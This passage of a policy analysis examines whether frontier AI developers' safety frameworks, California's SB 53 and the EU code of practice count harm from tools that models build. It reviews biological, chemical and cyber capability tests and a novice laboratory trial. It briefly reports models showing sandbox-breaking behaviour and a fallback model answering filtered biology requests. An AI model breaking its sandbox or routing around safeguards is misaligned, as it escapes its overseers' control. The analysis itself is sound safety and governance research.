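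The first argument for including new tools is the word "produced". Engineers who put a scaffold around a model would more naturally say that they had built a system around it or on top of it. The original also uses the word "also", paraphrased above as "as well", which suggests that the systems are something more than the model under test. Version 3.1 ties this part of the testing to specific threats and risk scenarios. If one of those scenarios involved a tool that Gemini had built, testers would have good reason to have Gemini build one.

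The case for scaffolds seems stronger, because testers add scaffolding and extra computing power to a model that is still running. The earlier wording, in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), makes the connection clearer. It had testers "equip the model with appropriate scaffolding" to make it more likely that they were also assessing such systems. Testing the equipped model was the way to test the system, which makes sense if the system contains the model. The list of changes in version 3.1 mentions more detail on risk management but no new kind of test.

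Google DeepMind uses the word "system" in the same way elsewhere, to mean something that includes the model. For Gemini 3 Pro, it studied how far the model, "if integrated into an AI system", could reduce the cost of cyber attacks. In the framework, it also expects faster AI research to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone".

The clause therefore most likely refers to scaffolds. On that reading, it would cover a hacking program that Gemini wrote and that calls Gemini at every step. A program that instead called a freely downloadable model from another company would be covered only under the saw interpretation. Testing Gemini with a good scaffold may still show that it can build tools, because an agent often writes small programs while working on a task, but the test won't show how dangerous such a program is without Gemini.

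The clause is also about how Google DeepMind tests its models, so it doesn't restrict what the thresholds count. The company assesses a new model before its first external release, and reassesses later versions if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the case that the risk is acceptable. A customer's discovery that Gemini could build a dangerous tool might not trigger a new assessment, because Gemini itself wouldn't have changed, though Google DeepMind does use monitoring after release as further evidence.

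### A world without generative AI

In the CBRN, cyber and manipulation levels, "additional" harm means harm beyond "a baseline without generative AI" (AI that produces text, images, code or other material). The baseline has no date, so it excludes any program written by any company's chatbot, however many people have downloaded the program. The dated baselines of OpenAI and Anthropic also exclude most such programs.

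The drawback of using a world without generative AI as the baseline is that Gemini may be blamed for other companies' work. Suppose attackers succeed 1% of the time without generative AI, 4% of the time with a published program that a rival's model wrote, and 5% of the time if they also have Gemini. Comparing 5% with 1% gives an increase of 4 percentage points, but Gemini added only one of them to what attackers could already do. It would be fairer to compare 1% with the success rate if Gemini were the only generative AI in the world. If Gemini could have written an equally good program, the increase might still be 4 points, all due to Gemini.

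Many biological design tools are also generative, since they produce new sequences. Taken literally, the baseline excludes even tools that universities trained without help from any general model. Google DeepMind probably meant chatbots and similar models, but the framework doesn't specify this.

In practice, the comparison can also include present-day AI. The experts who red-teamed Gemini 3 Pro compared its answers with what was on the web in 2025, which could have included programs written by models. Once a model has reached a threshold, Google DeepMind may judge its release acceptable partly because similar public models have weaker safeguards. That part of the framework concerns other models, so a published specialist tool isn't an obvious reason to accept more risk, but the list of considerations is open-ended.

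### Cyber attacks

A model reaches the cyber level if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to increase expected harm on a severe scale. The definition includes no reference scenarios and isn't limited to any kind of attacker, so it covers a state agency, a criminal gang or a teenager. Apart from the footnote on misuse, this wording is probably more open to the broad reading than any other biological or cyber threshold in the three frameworks.

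"High impact" excludes some harm. If thousands of people commit small frauds with a copied tool, the total losses may be severe, but no single attack has a high impact.

Google DeepMind's method for modelling cyber attacks also fits the broad reading. For Gemini 3 Pro, the company studied at least ten of the highest-impact attacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and worms. It divided each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final aim. One or two experts per case estimated what each phase had cost, and the company estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate.

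This method can count the savings from a tool even after the model that built it has stopped running. Suppose an attack costs $1 million, of which $400,000 pays for writing the malicious software. If Gemini can write the software for $20,000, the attack costs $620,000. Another attacker who gets a free copy pays $600,000 and doesn't need Gemini. The company's cases also include worms, which are an example of harm from finished software because they copy themselves from machine to machine after release.

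Google DeepMind lists four key skills for sophisticated cyberattacks: reconnaissance, tool development, tool usage and operational security (staying hidden). It defines tool development as "the ability to design and create software that is cybersecurity-specific". The company believes AI would make these attacks cheaper by automating the four skills. Google DeepMind therefore explicitly includes building tools in the cyber danger it looks for, whereas its published descriptions of CBRN testing concentrate on information.

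### The tracked level for weapons

The tracked CBRN level has the same limits on actors and scenarios as the critical level, but it requires only a "material risk" of attacks that could do significant harm. This doesn't settle whether harm done with tools counts, but a less powerful tool could affect whether a model reaches the tracked level. For example, a program that helped a small group poison a few dozen people might be relevant even if it added almost nothing to the expected harm from attacks on a severe scale.

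A model that reaches the tracked level needs an assessment of the remaining risk before release, but not a safety case. Cybersecurity has no tracked level, so no threshold would count a hacking tool built by a model if the tool could do significant but not severe harm.

### Machine-learning research

Neither of the critical levels for AI research is likely to apply when a model builds a specialist tool. A model reaches the acceleration level when Google has used it to accelerate AI development and AI progress is substantially faster than in the past. Programs that Gemini writes for researchers can contribute to this only by speeding up AI development, so a protein model that Gemini trains for a customer doesn't contribute.

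To reach the automation level, a model must be able to do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities", at about the same cost. Anthropic's similar test allows up to five times the cost. As with Anthropic's test, a general model will probably be able to fine-tune a specialist model long before it reaches this level. In October 2026, Google reported that some components of AI research were becoming automated, but that the whole process had not sped up significantly.

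Google DeepMind also left out some of the most relevant work when it tested Gemini 3 Pro for these levels. It used RE-Bench, a set of seven research tasks that each take people several hours, but omitted two of them because they required internet access. One was to fine-tune GPT-2, an older language model, to answer questions, and the other was to build a scaffold for solving programming problems.

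Google DeepMind recognises that one AI model can help people build another dangerous one. It warned in version 3.0 that misuse of a model's AI research abilities could lead to the "proliferation of other powerful AI models". Version 3.1 omits that sentence but still warns that access to a model at the acceleration level could help a threat actor reach "yet more powerful models and other critical capabilities", which could include designing weapons. But the Gemini 3 Pro report adds that most of the company's threat models for AI research involve well-resourced actors. A small group that fine-tunes a protein model with Gemini's help doesn't fit that description, so any harm it does would have to count under the CBRN levels.

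## Documents written for California and European law

Since 1 January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union has a code of practice for companies that offer general-purpose models there. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a document to meet these rules, separate from their voluntary frameworks. The thresholds in these documents are worded differently from the voluntary ones, so harm done with a model-built tool may count under one document but not another.

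AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text of SB 53, a California law. The law covers frontier models, which are general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers must publish a framework if their annual revenue is above $500 million. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both California and European law. The table shows how the first four of the five questions apply to the definitions in SB 53 and in OpenAI's document.

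| Definition | Subject | Verb | Whose abilities | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, weapons | A frontier model | "Providing" expert-level assistance | Nobody named | Public information from sources other than general models |
| SB 53, cyberattacks | A frontier model | "Engaging in conduct" | The model's own | The same |
| OpenAI, CBRN | OpenAI's frontier models | "Enabling" attacks or accidents | Malicious actors | None given |
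| OpenAI, cyber offence | OpenAI's frontier models | "Enabling" large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Malicious actors | None given |

### What the model must do under SB 53

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model gives expert-level help with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

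The phrase "materially contribute" favours the broad reading. If a customer builds a toxin-design program with a model and a stranger uses it to poison people, releasing the model contributed to the deaths. SB 53 doesn't define how large a material contribution must be. A case must also meet the second step, where the wording for weapons is very different from the wording for cyberattacks.

For weapons, the model must be "providing expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It seems wrong to read the incident so narrowly that the model has to be helping during the attack itself, because help in creating a weapon nearly always comes before anyone uses it. A delay between Claude writing a program and someone using it therefore doesn't exclude the harm.

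It is less clear whether writing a program for someone with an innocent purpose counts as help in creating a weapon. The clause doesn't require the attacker to have used the model, or anyone to have told the model about a weapon. Someone could still argue that the model helped to create a program, and that only the attacker created a weapon. Lawmakers instructed courts to interpret the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes", which favours counting such a program if it gives its users an expert's skill.

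The wording on cyberattacks clearly favours the narrow reading, because the model itself must be "engaging in conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a stranger runs a hacking program that Claude wrote, the stranger is carrying out the attack. Even if the program works unattended, it isn't a frontier model. A specialist model that Claude trained for the job wouldn't be one either, because a frontier model must have broad training data and general abilities as well as enormous computing power.

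The clause covers even less than the narrow reading does, since it excludes harm by a criminal who follows a chatbot's instructions step by step. The lawmakers' opening findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking", which could easily include both such help and hacking tools. But a liberal interpretation of the act can't reasonably remove the requirement that the model act without human oversight. Harm done with a tool therefore counts under the clause only when the model uses the tool in its own attack, or when the tool calls the model and leaves the decisions to it.

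Under SB 53, deaths that a model contributes to count only if they also arise from one of the three kinds of conduct listed in the statute. Future of Privacy Forum's summary, *California's SB 53*, leaves out this limit and lists contributing to mass death, helping with a weapon and attacking without human intervention as alternatives. As summarized, the law would cover deaths from a hacking tool simply because the model contributed to them.

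### Other software and public information

SB 53 excludes harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute". This implies that such harm can count if the model did contribute materially. A model that wrote the other software will usually have contributed more than one that only ran it, so the exclusion gives some support to the broad reading. But an exclusion can only narrow the definition, so it can't bring hacking tools back into it.

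The definition already requires that the developer's conduct make a material contribution, and the exclusion adds a separate test of what the model itself contributed. Suppose a company sells an app that pairs Claude with a toxin-design program, and Claude only puts the results into tables. The release of Claude may have made the app easier to sell, but the exclusion would probably apply because Claude itself added almost nothing to the danger.

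A material contribution also differs from uplift. Suppose an attacker uses a program that GPT wrote, although he could have written an equally good one himself in a week. GPT gave him almost no uplift, but its program still contributed to the attack in the ordinary sense. Some harm could therefore count under SB 53 even though a developer who measures only uplift over a baseline would leave it out.

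Another exclusion in SB 53 partly serves as a baseline. It excludes the risk from information that a model outputs if something substantially similar is publicly available "from a source other than a foundation model" (the law's term for a general model). If GPT rewrites a program that a university has already published, the risk probably doesn't count. If someone posts a program that Claude wrote, the answer depends on whether its source is the website or Claude. Claude seems the better answer, because otherwise anyone could exempt a model's output by posting it online. On that interpretation, SB 53 resembles Google DeepMind's baseline of a world without generative AI. The exclusion covers only "information", which includes source code but may not include everything a working program does for its owner.

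Copying a tool matters less under SB 53 because the harm must come from a single incident. If 100 people use copies of one tool in separate attacks that each kill 10 people, the total is 1,000 deaths, but no incident passes the law's threshold of 50. For single attacks, the law is stricter than OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework, which defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A tool that helped someone kill 60 people at once could meet SB 53's threshold but fall below OpenAI's.

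### The European code and OpenAI's definitions

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice covers "systemic risks". METR's (2025) example of the kind of framework the code calls for defines these as risks that "could reasonably foreseeably cause large-scale harm" to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. This definition requires only that the harmful outcome be foreseeable, so it fits the broad reading. The example covers cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and a company must also look for risks specific to its model. But in the August version (METR, 2025), the tiers that trigger safeguards depend on "model capabilities". A company could therefore recognise harm from tools a model builds as a systemic risk and still have no tier that tracks it.

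OpenAI gives more detailed definitions in its legal document, which is also its public summary under the European code. It defines cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or by significantly increasing the impact of their operations. It mentions automated discovery of flaws, exploit generation and the scaling of attacks as possible means.

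An AI model can lower the barrier to entry for people who have never used it, by building a tool that makes attacks easier for anyone who obtains it. The definition also covers the hospital engineer who published a flaw-finding program for other defenders. She needn't be malicious, as long as the program makes attacks easier for people who are. This definition therefore supports the broad reading more than SB 53's cyber clause or any of the voluntary cyber thresholds do. Like Google DeepMind's cyber level, it would still leave out a wave of small frauds.

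OpenAI defines CBRN risk in nearly the same way but also includes accidents. If a researcher used a model-built program to design a dangerous virus and the virus accidentally escaped from her laboratory, the harm could count. The definition covers every stage from design to use, so help with one stage seems to be enough.

OpenAI uses tiers to judge how dangerous a model is, and these are less likely than the definitions above to count harm done with tools the model builds. The third tier for cyber offence has the same wording as the voluntary Critical threshold. The second copies most of the voluntary High threshold but adds that the model must give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". The voluntary threshold would include a criminal working alone with a copied tool, but he isn't an organisation. The examples for this tier describe a model that runs long, stealthy campaigns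 itself.

The second CBRN tier repeats the voluntary threshold about helping novices. OpenAI's example is accurate, detailed information "similar to direct interactions with subject matter experts", along with successful troubleshooting. This describes a conversation, so tests built around it would miss a program that an expert had built for novices. But examples don't limit a tier unless OpenAI treats them as a complete list, and OpenAI describes the final decision as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

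OpenAI also says it will update its report on a released model covered by the EU AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to think that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds. One reason it gives is that "the model's use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". The model's use would change if customers began using GPT to build programs that run on their own laptops, although those programs wouldn't be integrations into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI also says it may detect safety incidents by reviewing activity outside its own platform, which is where a published tool would appear.

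The code could help settle who has to consider such tools. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, companies that sign the code must base decisions to develop, release and use a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. They must also assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the organisation. If a company identifies a risk from model-built tools, someone there should therefore be responsible for it. How to measure that risk is less clear, as Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the industry was "still developing best practices for assessing the systemic risks identified in the Code".

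### Anthropic's cyber tiers and a Google equivalent

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), it was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53. The framework covers cyber offence and all four CBRN risks, and Anthropic describes "our tiered system for evaluating model capabilities against these risk categories". It therefore has cyber tiers, which the Responsible Scaling Policy lacks, and includes the nuclear and radiological risks that the policy's weapons thresholds no longer name. Anthropic kept this division between the framework and the policy when it updated the account of its commitments in July 2026.

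Anthropic's public summaries call the risk "cyber offense" without defining it further, so they don't show whether its cyber tiers count harm done with a hacking program that Claude wrote. The tiers would count it if they resemble OpenAI's definition of cyber offence, but not if they follow SB 53 closely, because they would then concern attacks that Claude carries out alone. The question has become more pressing as the models have improved. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber abilities of any models it had released.

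Google may not have a separate compliance document. Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* preserves METR's list of company policies as it stood in March 2026. The list has a compliance framework for Anthropic, but for Google DeepMind it has only versions of the Frontier Safety Framework. This is weak evidence, because the list has no compliance document for OpenAI either. If Google does use the Frontier Safety Framework to comply with SB 53, the wording of its thresholds carries legal weight, including the footnote that describes misuse as threat actors using the model.

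### Which document governs

The compliance documents govern for legal purposes. OpenAI calls the Frontier Governance Framework its "Frontier AI Framework" under the California law, and Anthropic says its compliance framework serves that purpose while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. A company has to count harm done with tools its model builds if its compliance document does, even if its voluntary document doesn't. If only the voluntary document counts that harm, the company has made a public promise that California may have no power to enforce.

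The companies' labels may not completely settle which documents are legally binding. SB 53 defines a framework by its function, as the "documented technical and organizational protocols" for handling catastrophic risks, and the voluntary frameworks also contain such protocols. OpenAI writes that its two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it decides on releases. California's attorney general could therefore argue that parts of the voluntary frameworks are binding too.

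SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework, so if a company's compliance document uses a broader definition than the statute, that definition could bind the company. OpenAI could reply that a framework under the law covers only catastrophic risks as the statute defines them, and that anything further is voluntary. The difference matters most for hacking tools, which OpenAI's definition seems to include and the statute's cyber clause excludes.

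In the text that AGORA reproduces, a large developer can pay up to $1 million for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, or making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, as well as for failing to follow its own framework, the only violation in Anterola and colleagues' summary of the penalties. The rule on misleading statements would also apply to claims in a voluntary framework. A developer might break it by telling the public that it had assessed all catastrophic misuse when it had privately decided to ignore weapons tools built by a model. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and because the wording is so unclear, a developer could often defend the narrow reading on those grounds.

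Only the attorney general can bring a case. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Outsiders are unlikely to discover that a company left tools out of a threat model unless an employee reports the omission or somebody gets hurt.

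A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, and these incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred. If a weapon made with a Claude-built program killed 60 people, Anthropic would have to decide within those 15 days whether Claude had provided expert-level assistance. Members of the public can also report incidents, so the state could hear about the attack even if Anthropic decided that it didn't count.

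## Biological and chemical tests and tools that models have built

A developer that never asks its model to build a tool is unlikely to notice when the model reaches a threshold that counts harm done with model-built tools. OpenAI and Anthropic publish most of their biological and chemical test results in their system cards. Their tests require the model to do one of four things: answer questions, guide laboratory work, operate an existing design tool, or build a new one.

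According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats the model as High but not Critical in biology and chemistry. Anthropic's fullest results are for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on the same kinds of tests. Anthropic treats all three Claude models as having reached CB-1, its threshold for known weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. The table gives the most informative test in each group.

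| What the model does | Test | Compared with | Result | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions | Virology questions (both companies) | 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1% | Astra 55.8%, Mythos 5.1 58% | 31% at OpenAI, 22.1% at Anthropic |
| Guides laboratory work | Two-day planning exercise (Anthropic) | Specialists who also had the model | With Mythos 5, two of three non-specialist teams beat every specialist team | None given |
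| Operates an existing tool | Forecasting mutations (OpenAI) | A statistical baseline | Astra 13.13, where lower is better | 9.40 |
| Builds a new tool | RNA prediction and design (Anthropic) | 57 professionals in machine learning for biology | Mythos 5.1 above the 90th percentile for prediction | 75th percentile, then the best person |

Every group has at least one entry, but the one for laboratory work does not involve a laboratory. The tests listed for these models include no new trial in which people carry out experiments. OpenAI refers to earlier trials of that kind and says more of them might change its view that Astra should count as High.

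Google DeepMind's tests are harder to classify. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares what seven companies had published by July 2025, found a high level of detail for Claude 4 Opus, with more than ten biological and chemical tests, and a moderate level for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the red-teaming described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, experts try to draw useful information out of the model. This tests how the model answers questions, so it can't show whether Gemini could train a design program.

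### Questions about laboratory work

OpenAI suspects that a novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, including the tacit knowledge gained by doing experiments. Its four tests for this are all sets of questions. In the virology set, made by the non-profit SecureBio, each question describes a laboratory problem and lists several statements about it. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. OpenAI and Anthropic both use this set, but OpenAI's cut-off is roughly the 80th percentile of expert scores, while Anthropic's is the experts' average.

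Astra exceeded the cut-off on three of the four tests. On the fourth, about errors in published procedures, it scored 45.4% against a cut-off of 54%, even though OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. On 60 questions about tacit knowledge, counting refusals as correct raised Astra's score from 63.3% to 90%, which put it above the 80% cut-off.

Anthropic also sets two longer tasks in which a model plans a complex virology project from start to finish. The cut-off is 0.80, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Mythos 5 had scored 0.77 on one of the tasks, lower than an older model, partly because it wrote shorter answers and left out small steps that the graders reward.

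These tests provide a good deal of evidence about whether a model could advise someone, but very little about whether it could build tools. A general model could be excellent at training design programs yet know little about why an experiment went wrong.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested direct help from AI models in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. A randomly chosen 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, while the other 76 had only the internet.

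The main outcome was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four people with the models did (5.2%), as did five people without them (6.6%).

Too few people finished to conclude that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the results of all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also got further on average, and for 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of that group completed the step.

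The trial measured direct help well, but it wasn't designed to measure what people could do with a tool that a model had built. The participants worked alone, on Chromebooks, in four-hour sessions, so they were unlikely to build substantial software, and nobody gave them software that an expert had built. They also had little reason to design anything, because the researchers supplied the target sequences.

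The trial also would not have measured any help from a program that Claude had written earlier and somebody had put online. The researchers blocked the internet group from using language models but not ordinary software, so both groups could have used the program. If it had doubled the success rate in both, the ratio between them would have stayed the same.

Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the effect of "additional scaffolding and tools", but their transcripts suggest that tools could matter. In the cloning task, which involves joining pieces of DNA, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. They note that newer systems specialised in biology make significantly fewer errors in sequence analysis.

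A future trial could add a third group that has the internet and a program an expert built with the model, but not the model itself. Comparing this group with the internet-only group would measure what the program adds. The tasks could again be harmless stand-ins. The trial would need to be large. If 6.6% of people succeed with the internet alone and the program doubles that rate, a standard calculation shows that the trial would need about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

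### Planning exercises

Anthropic's own trials with human participants test planning. For Mythos 5, five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models, planned a catastrophic biological attack. According to Anthropic, the teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had at least one critical gap. In a similar trial for chemistry, seven chemists could use the model and three had only the internet. The group with the model did better, but the comparison group was very small.

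The automated tests in Anthropic's list are all biological, so its chemistry results depend on people's ratings, which can vary widely. Anthropic reports that two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero out of four.

In the two-day exercise in the table, biologists each worked with an expert in using language models to design a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Only some of the biologists specialised in plant disease. With Mythos 5, the non-specialists did better overall than the specialists. The specialists did slightly better with Mythos 5.1, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs.

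This comparison suits CB-2, which depends on whether a model makes a scarce specialist unnecessary. But every team had the model, so the exercise didn't directly measure how much the model helped. To estimate that, Anthropic relied on the graders' guess that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

In November, with different problems and Mythos 5.2, the equivalent guess was 15 working days, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Thezvi agrees that the model hasn't reached CB-2 but wants Anthropic to explain what higher number would have changed its decision. The same question applies to tools, because a team could write a useful program during the two days and it's unclear how much that would add to the plan's score.

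### Operating existing design tools

OpenAI has recently replaced some of its tests for the Critical threshold. In one new test, the model follows viruses that infect bacteria and forecasts which mutations will appear next. OpenAI gives it standard analysis software and several published biological AI models, so the test measures how well a general model uses tools that other people built. Astra's error score was 13.13, and a version trained not to refuse scored 12.58. Lower scores are better, and both were well above the cut-off of 9.40. OpenAI based the cut-off on patterns in similar experiments, internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls its approach preliminary.

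A test that OpenAI is retiring compared Astra's DNA designs with those of a free design program. Astra's were better only 11.3% of the time, against a cut-off of 90%. Doing worse than a specialist tool is weak evidence that a general model is safe, because a model that can run the tool for a user can offer the tool's designs as well as its own.

OpenAI dropped the test for a different reason. Another AI model judged the designs, so a higher score might have meant that Astra had become better at biology, or only that it had learned to imitate the judge's mistakes. Anthropic has similar doubts about a test of whether models can get dangerous DNA orders past gene synthesis companies' screening, and plans to drop it because a good score may not mean that the designed DNA would work.

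### Building and training new tools

In Anthropic's RNA test, the model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a number from an unexplained measurement. It must predict the numbers for new sequences, then design sequences with the highest numbers it can. Doing this well usually means training a small predictive model on the data, so the general model is building a specialist tool. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, which created the test, had already given it to 57 people from the top of the US job market in this field, who had two to three hours. Each Claude model had about two hours of computing time and minimal prompting.

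Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored above the 75th percentile of these people on design and above the 90th on prediction. In one of its eight attempts, it predicted better than the best person. When the researchers gave it reports on eight earlier attempts by an older model, and a day to work instead of two hours, it improved on every measure.

This is good evidence that a general model can train a useful specialist model on its own. The data were unpublished, so Claude couldn't have memorised the answers, and the comparison group was strong. But the task was short, and Dyno supplied the data ready to use, whereas collecting good data is often a large part of such work. The test measured how well the trained program made predictions for new sequences of the same kind, not whether a person with no training could have used it for anything.

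Anthropic tests tool building more directly in another Dyno task, in which the general model must predict which altered versions of a harmless virus's protein shell will assemble correctly. In one condition, it has only its own knowledge. In another, it can use a published protein model. In the rest, it has no ready-made protein model and is told to train its own on public data, with a single graphics processor and 24 hours.

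Several earlier Claude models scored lower when given some of the training data than when given none, because the data came partly from a related virus and could mislead them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's score did not drop, and took this as a sign of better scientific judgement.

But Anthropic's cut-off applies only to the condition in which the model has no tools or training data. A general model with modest knowledge of its own could train an outstanding specialist model and still stay below the cut-off. In effect, Anthropic scores this test by the narrow reading, probably without meaning to. The other conditions have no fixed warning level, but they still influence Anthropic's decision. It listed the result with the misleading data among its strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might have reached CB-2.

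OpenAI runs its own version of the task, also from Dyno, and scores it differently. The model receives 5,000 labelled sequences and a programming environment, then ranks 1,100 new sequences. Training a predictor is an obvious way to use so many examples, but the task doesn't require it. A perfect ranking would score 1, and the cut-off is 0.600. Astra scored 0.528, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, while a simple use of a published protein model scored 0.288. In a similar test on the effects of changes to a human protein, Astra scored 0.40 against a cut-off of 0.60.

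If Astra trained a predictor for either test, building that tool counted directly toward the Critical cut-off. It also affected the final rating more at OpenAI than it would have at Anthropic. OpenAI concluded that Astra was below Critical because it missed the cut-off on all four current tests, while Anthropic regards automated tests as necessary but not sufficient and relies more on overall judgement.

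Tools carry limited weight in that judgement. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 stayed below CB-2 because it lacked original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, misreported findings from the literature, and had trouble choosing the right level of technical detail. All four weaknesses concern the model's advice to researchers. A specialist model could make up for some of the missing ideas, because it can score thousands of candidates that nobody would have thought to propose. It would not fix poor strategy, though a well-funded team might have its own strategist.

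The tests are also relevant to Anthropic's safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when Anthropic's filters block a biology request to the widely available Fable 5.2, the older Claude Opus 5 answers it. Anthropic also filters weapons requests to its other recent models, so a plainly dangerous request should still fail. But Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5.1 on both Dyno tasks in the September results, so switching to it may reduce the quality of ordinary-looking biology software less than Anthropic would like.

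### Rebuilding published models

SecureBio tested whether AI agents can, on their own, reproduce biological AI models from the papers that describe them, and OpenAI reports the results in its system card. Across six tasks, a version of Astra trained not to refuse reached 83% of the performance reported in the papers, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also the first model SecureBio had tested that produced "designable" proteins, roughly those that software predicts will fold as intended, within the limits on time and computing power.

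Rebuilding a model is easier than inventing one because a paper already explains much of what an agent needs to do. The 83% figure is also hard to interpret in practice. If the original model's predictions had a correlation of 0.60 with the truth, the copy's would be about 0.50, and the copy might be nearly as useful for sorting candidates or too inaccurate to rely on. The published summary doesn't compare the agents with human engineers, who might not have matched the papers either.

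Rebuilding a model adds little danger if anyone can already download the original. It matters more if its developers kept the original private or removed hazardous data before training it, because a copy could undo that protection. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing this case, among others, but SecureBio's overall score doesn't distinguish it from harmless cases.

In explaining why it kept Astra below Critical, OpenAI cites only its own four tests and gives no cut-off for SecureBio's. It also doesn't cite or give a cut-off for some relevant tests in its AI self-improvement category, which check whether a model can improve an existing AI model for a new task in a limited time and whether it can win data science competitions by training models. A model that can do both could probably train a specialist model for biology if it had the data. But a high score on those tests counts toward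 a threshold for AI research, which Astra hadn't reached, and doesn't directly affect its biological rating.

OpenAI has since moved closer to testing models' ability to build biological tools. In its EUREKA-Bench test, models must develop new prediction methods, which is harder than copying published ones. If OpenAI set a cut-off for this exploratory test, that ability could raise a model's rating even if the model's own answers hadn't improved.

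### Is laboratory work the real bottleneck?

None of this matters much if the difficulty of laboratory work, rather than design, stops people from making biological weapons. The trial with novices supports that view. More than 90% of each group failed to complete the core tasks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts. Outside a trial, they would also have had to obtain the materials and set up the laboratory. The teams in Anthropic's planning trial likewise found Mythos 5 least helpful with acquisition and production.

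The objection is strongest for thresholds about novices and known weapons. A novice trying to copy an existing weapon has nothing new to design, so a design program adds very little.

It is weaker for novel weapons, because those thresholds concern experts and well-funded teams who can already do much of the laboratory work. OpenAI considers original ideas and the design of new pathogens important bottlenecks at its Critical level, and chose its tests accordingly.

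Better design can also save laboratory work. Suppose the chemist who wants a cold-water enzyme can test one candidate a week. If one candidate in 50 works, she will need about 50 weeks on average. If a program picks better candidates, so that one in 10 works, she will need about 10 weeks, even though she is no more skilled at the bench. Both companies justify their prediction tests partly on these grounds.

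The chances of success at each step of a project also multiply. Suppose a project needs a good design and successful production, and that production succeeds 5% of the time. If a tool raises the chance of a good design from 10% to 50%, the chance of overall success rises from 0.5% to 2.5%. Both figures are low because production is difficult, but the tool makes success five times as likely. A developer that applies the broad reading should therefore give less weight to harm done with design tools because laboratory production is difficult, but should still count it.

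The trial also gives some reason to doubt that the difficulty is mostly manual. The researchers expected growing cells to be hard because people traditionally learn the skills from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Cloning, which requires sequence analysis as well as manual skill, went much worse than they had expected. Some model-built tools could also help with the laboratory stage. Hong and colleagues say that easier interfaces and the automation of laboratory work could change their results.

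Nobody can tell from the computer tests how often a promising design would work. Anthropic acknowledges that it couldn't check Mythos 5's biological designs in a laboratory before release. The trial used models from mid-2025, so their mistakes in sequence analysis are weak evidence about models that now match professionals on the RNA test. The trial's evidence about the physical work will probably stay relevant for longer.

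## Cyber tests and tools that models have built

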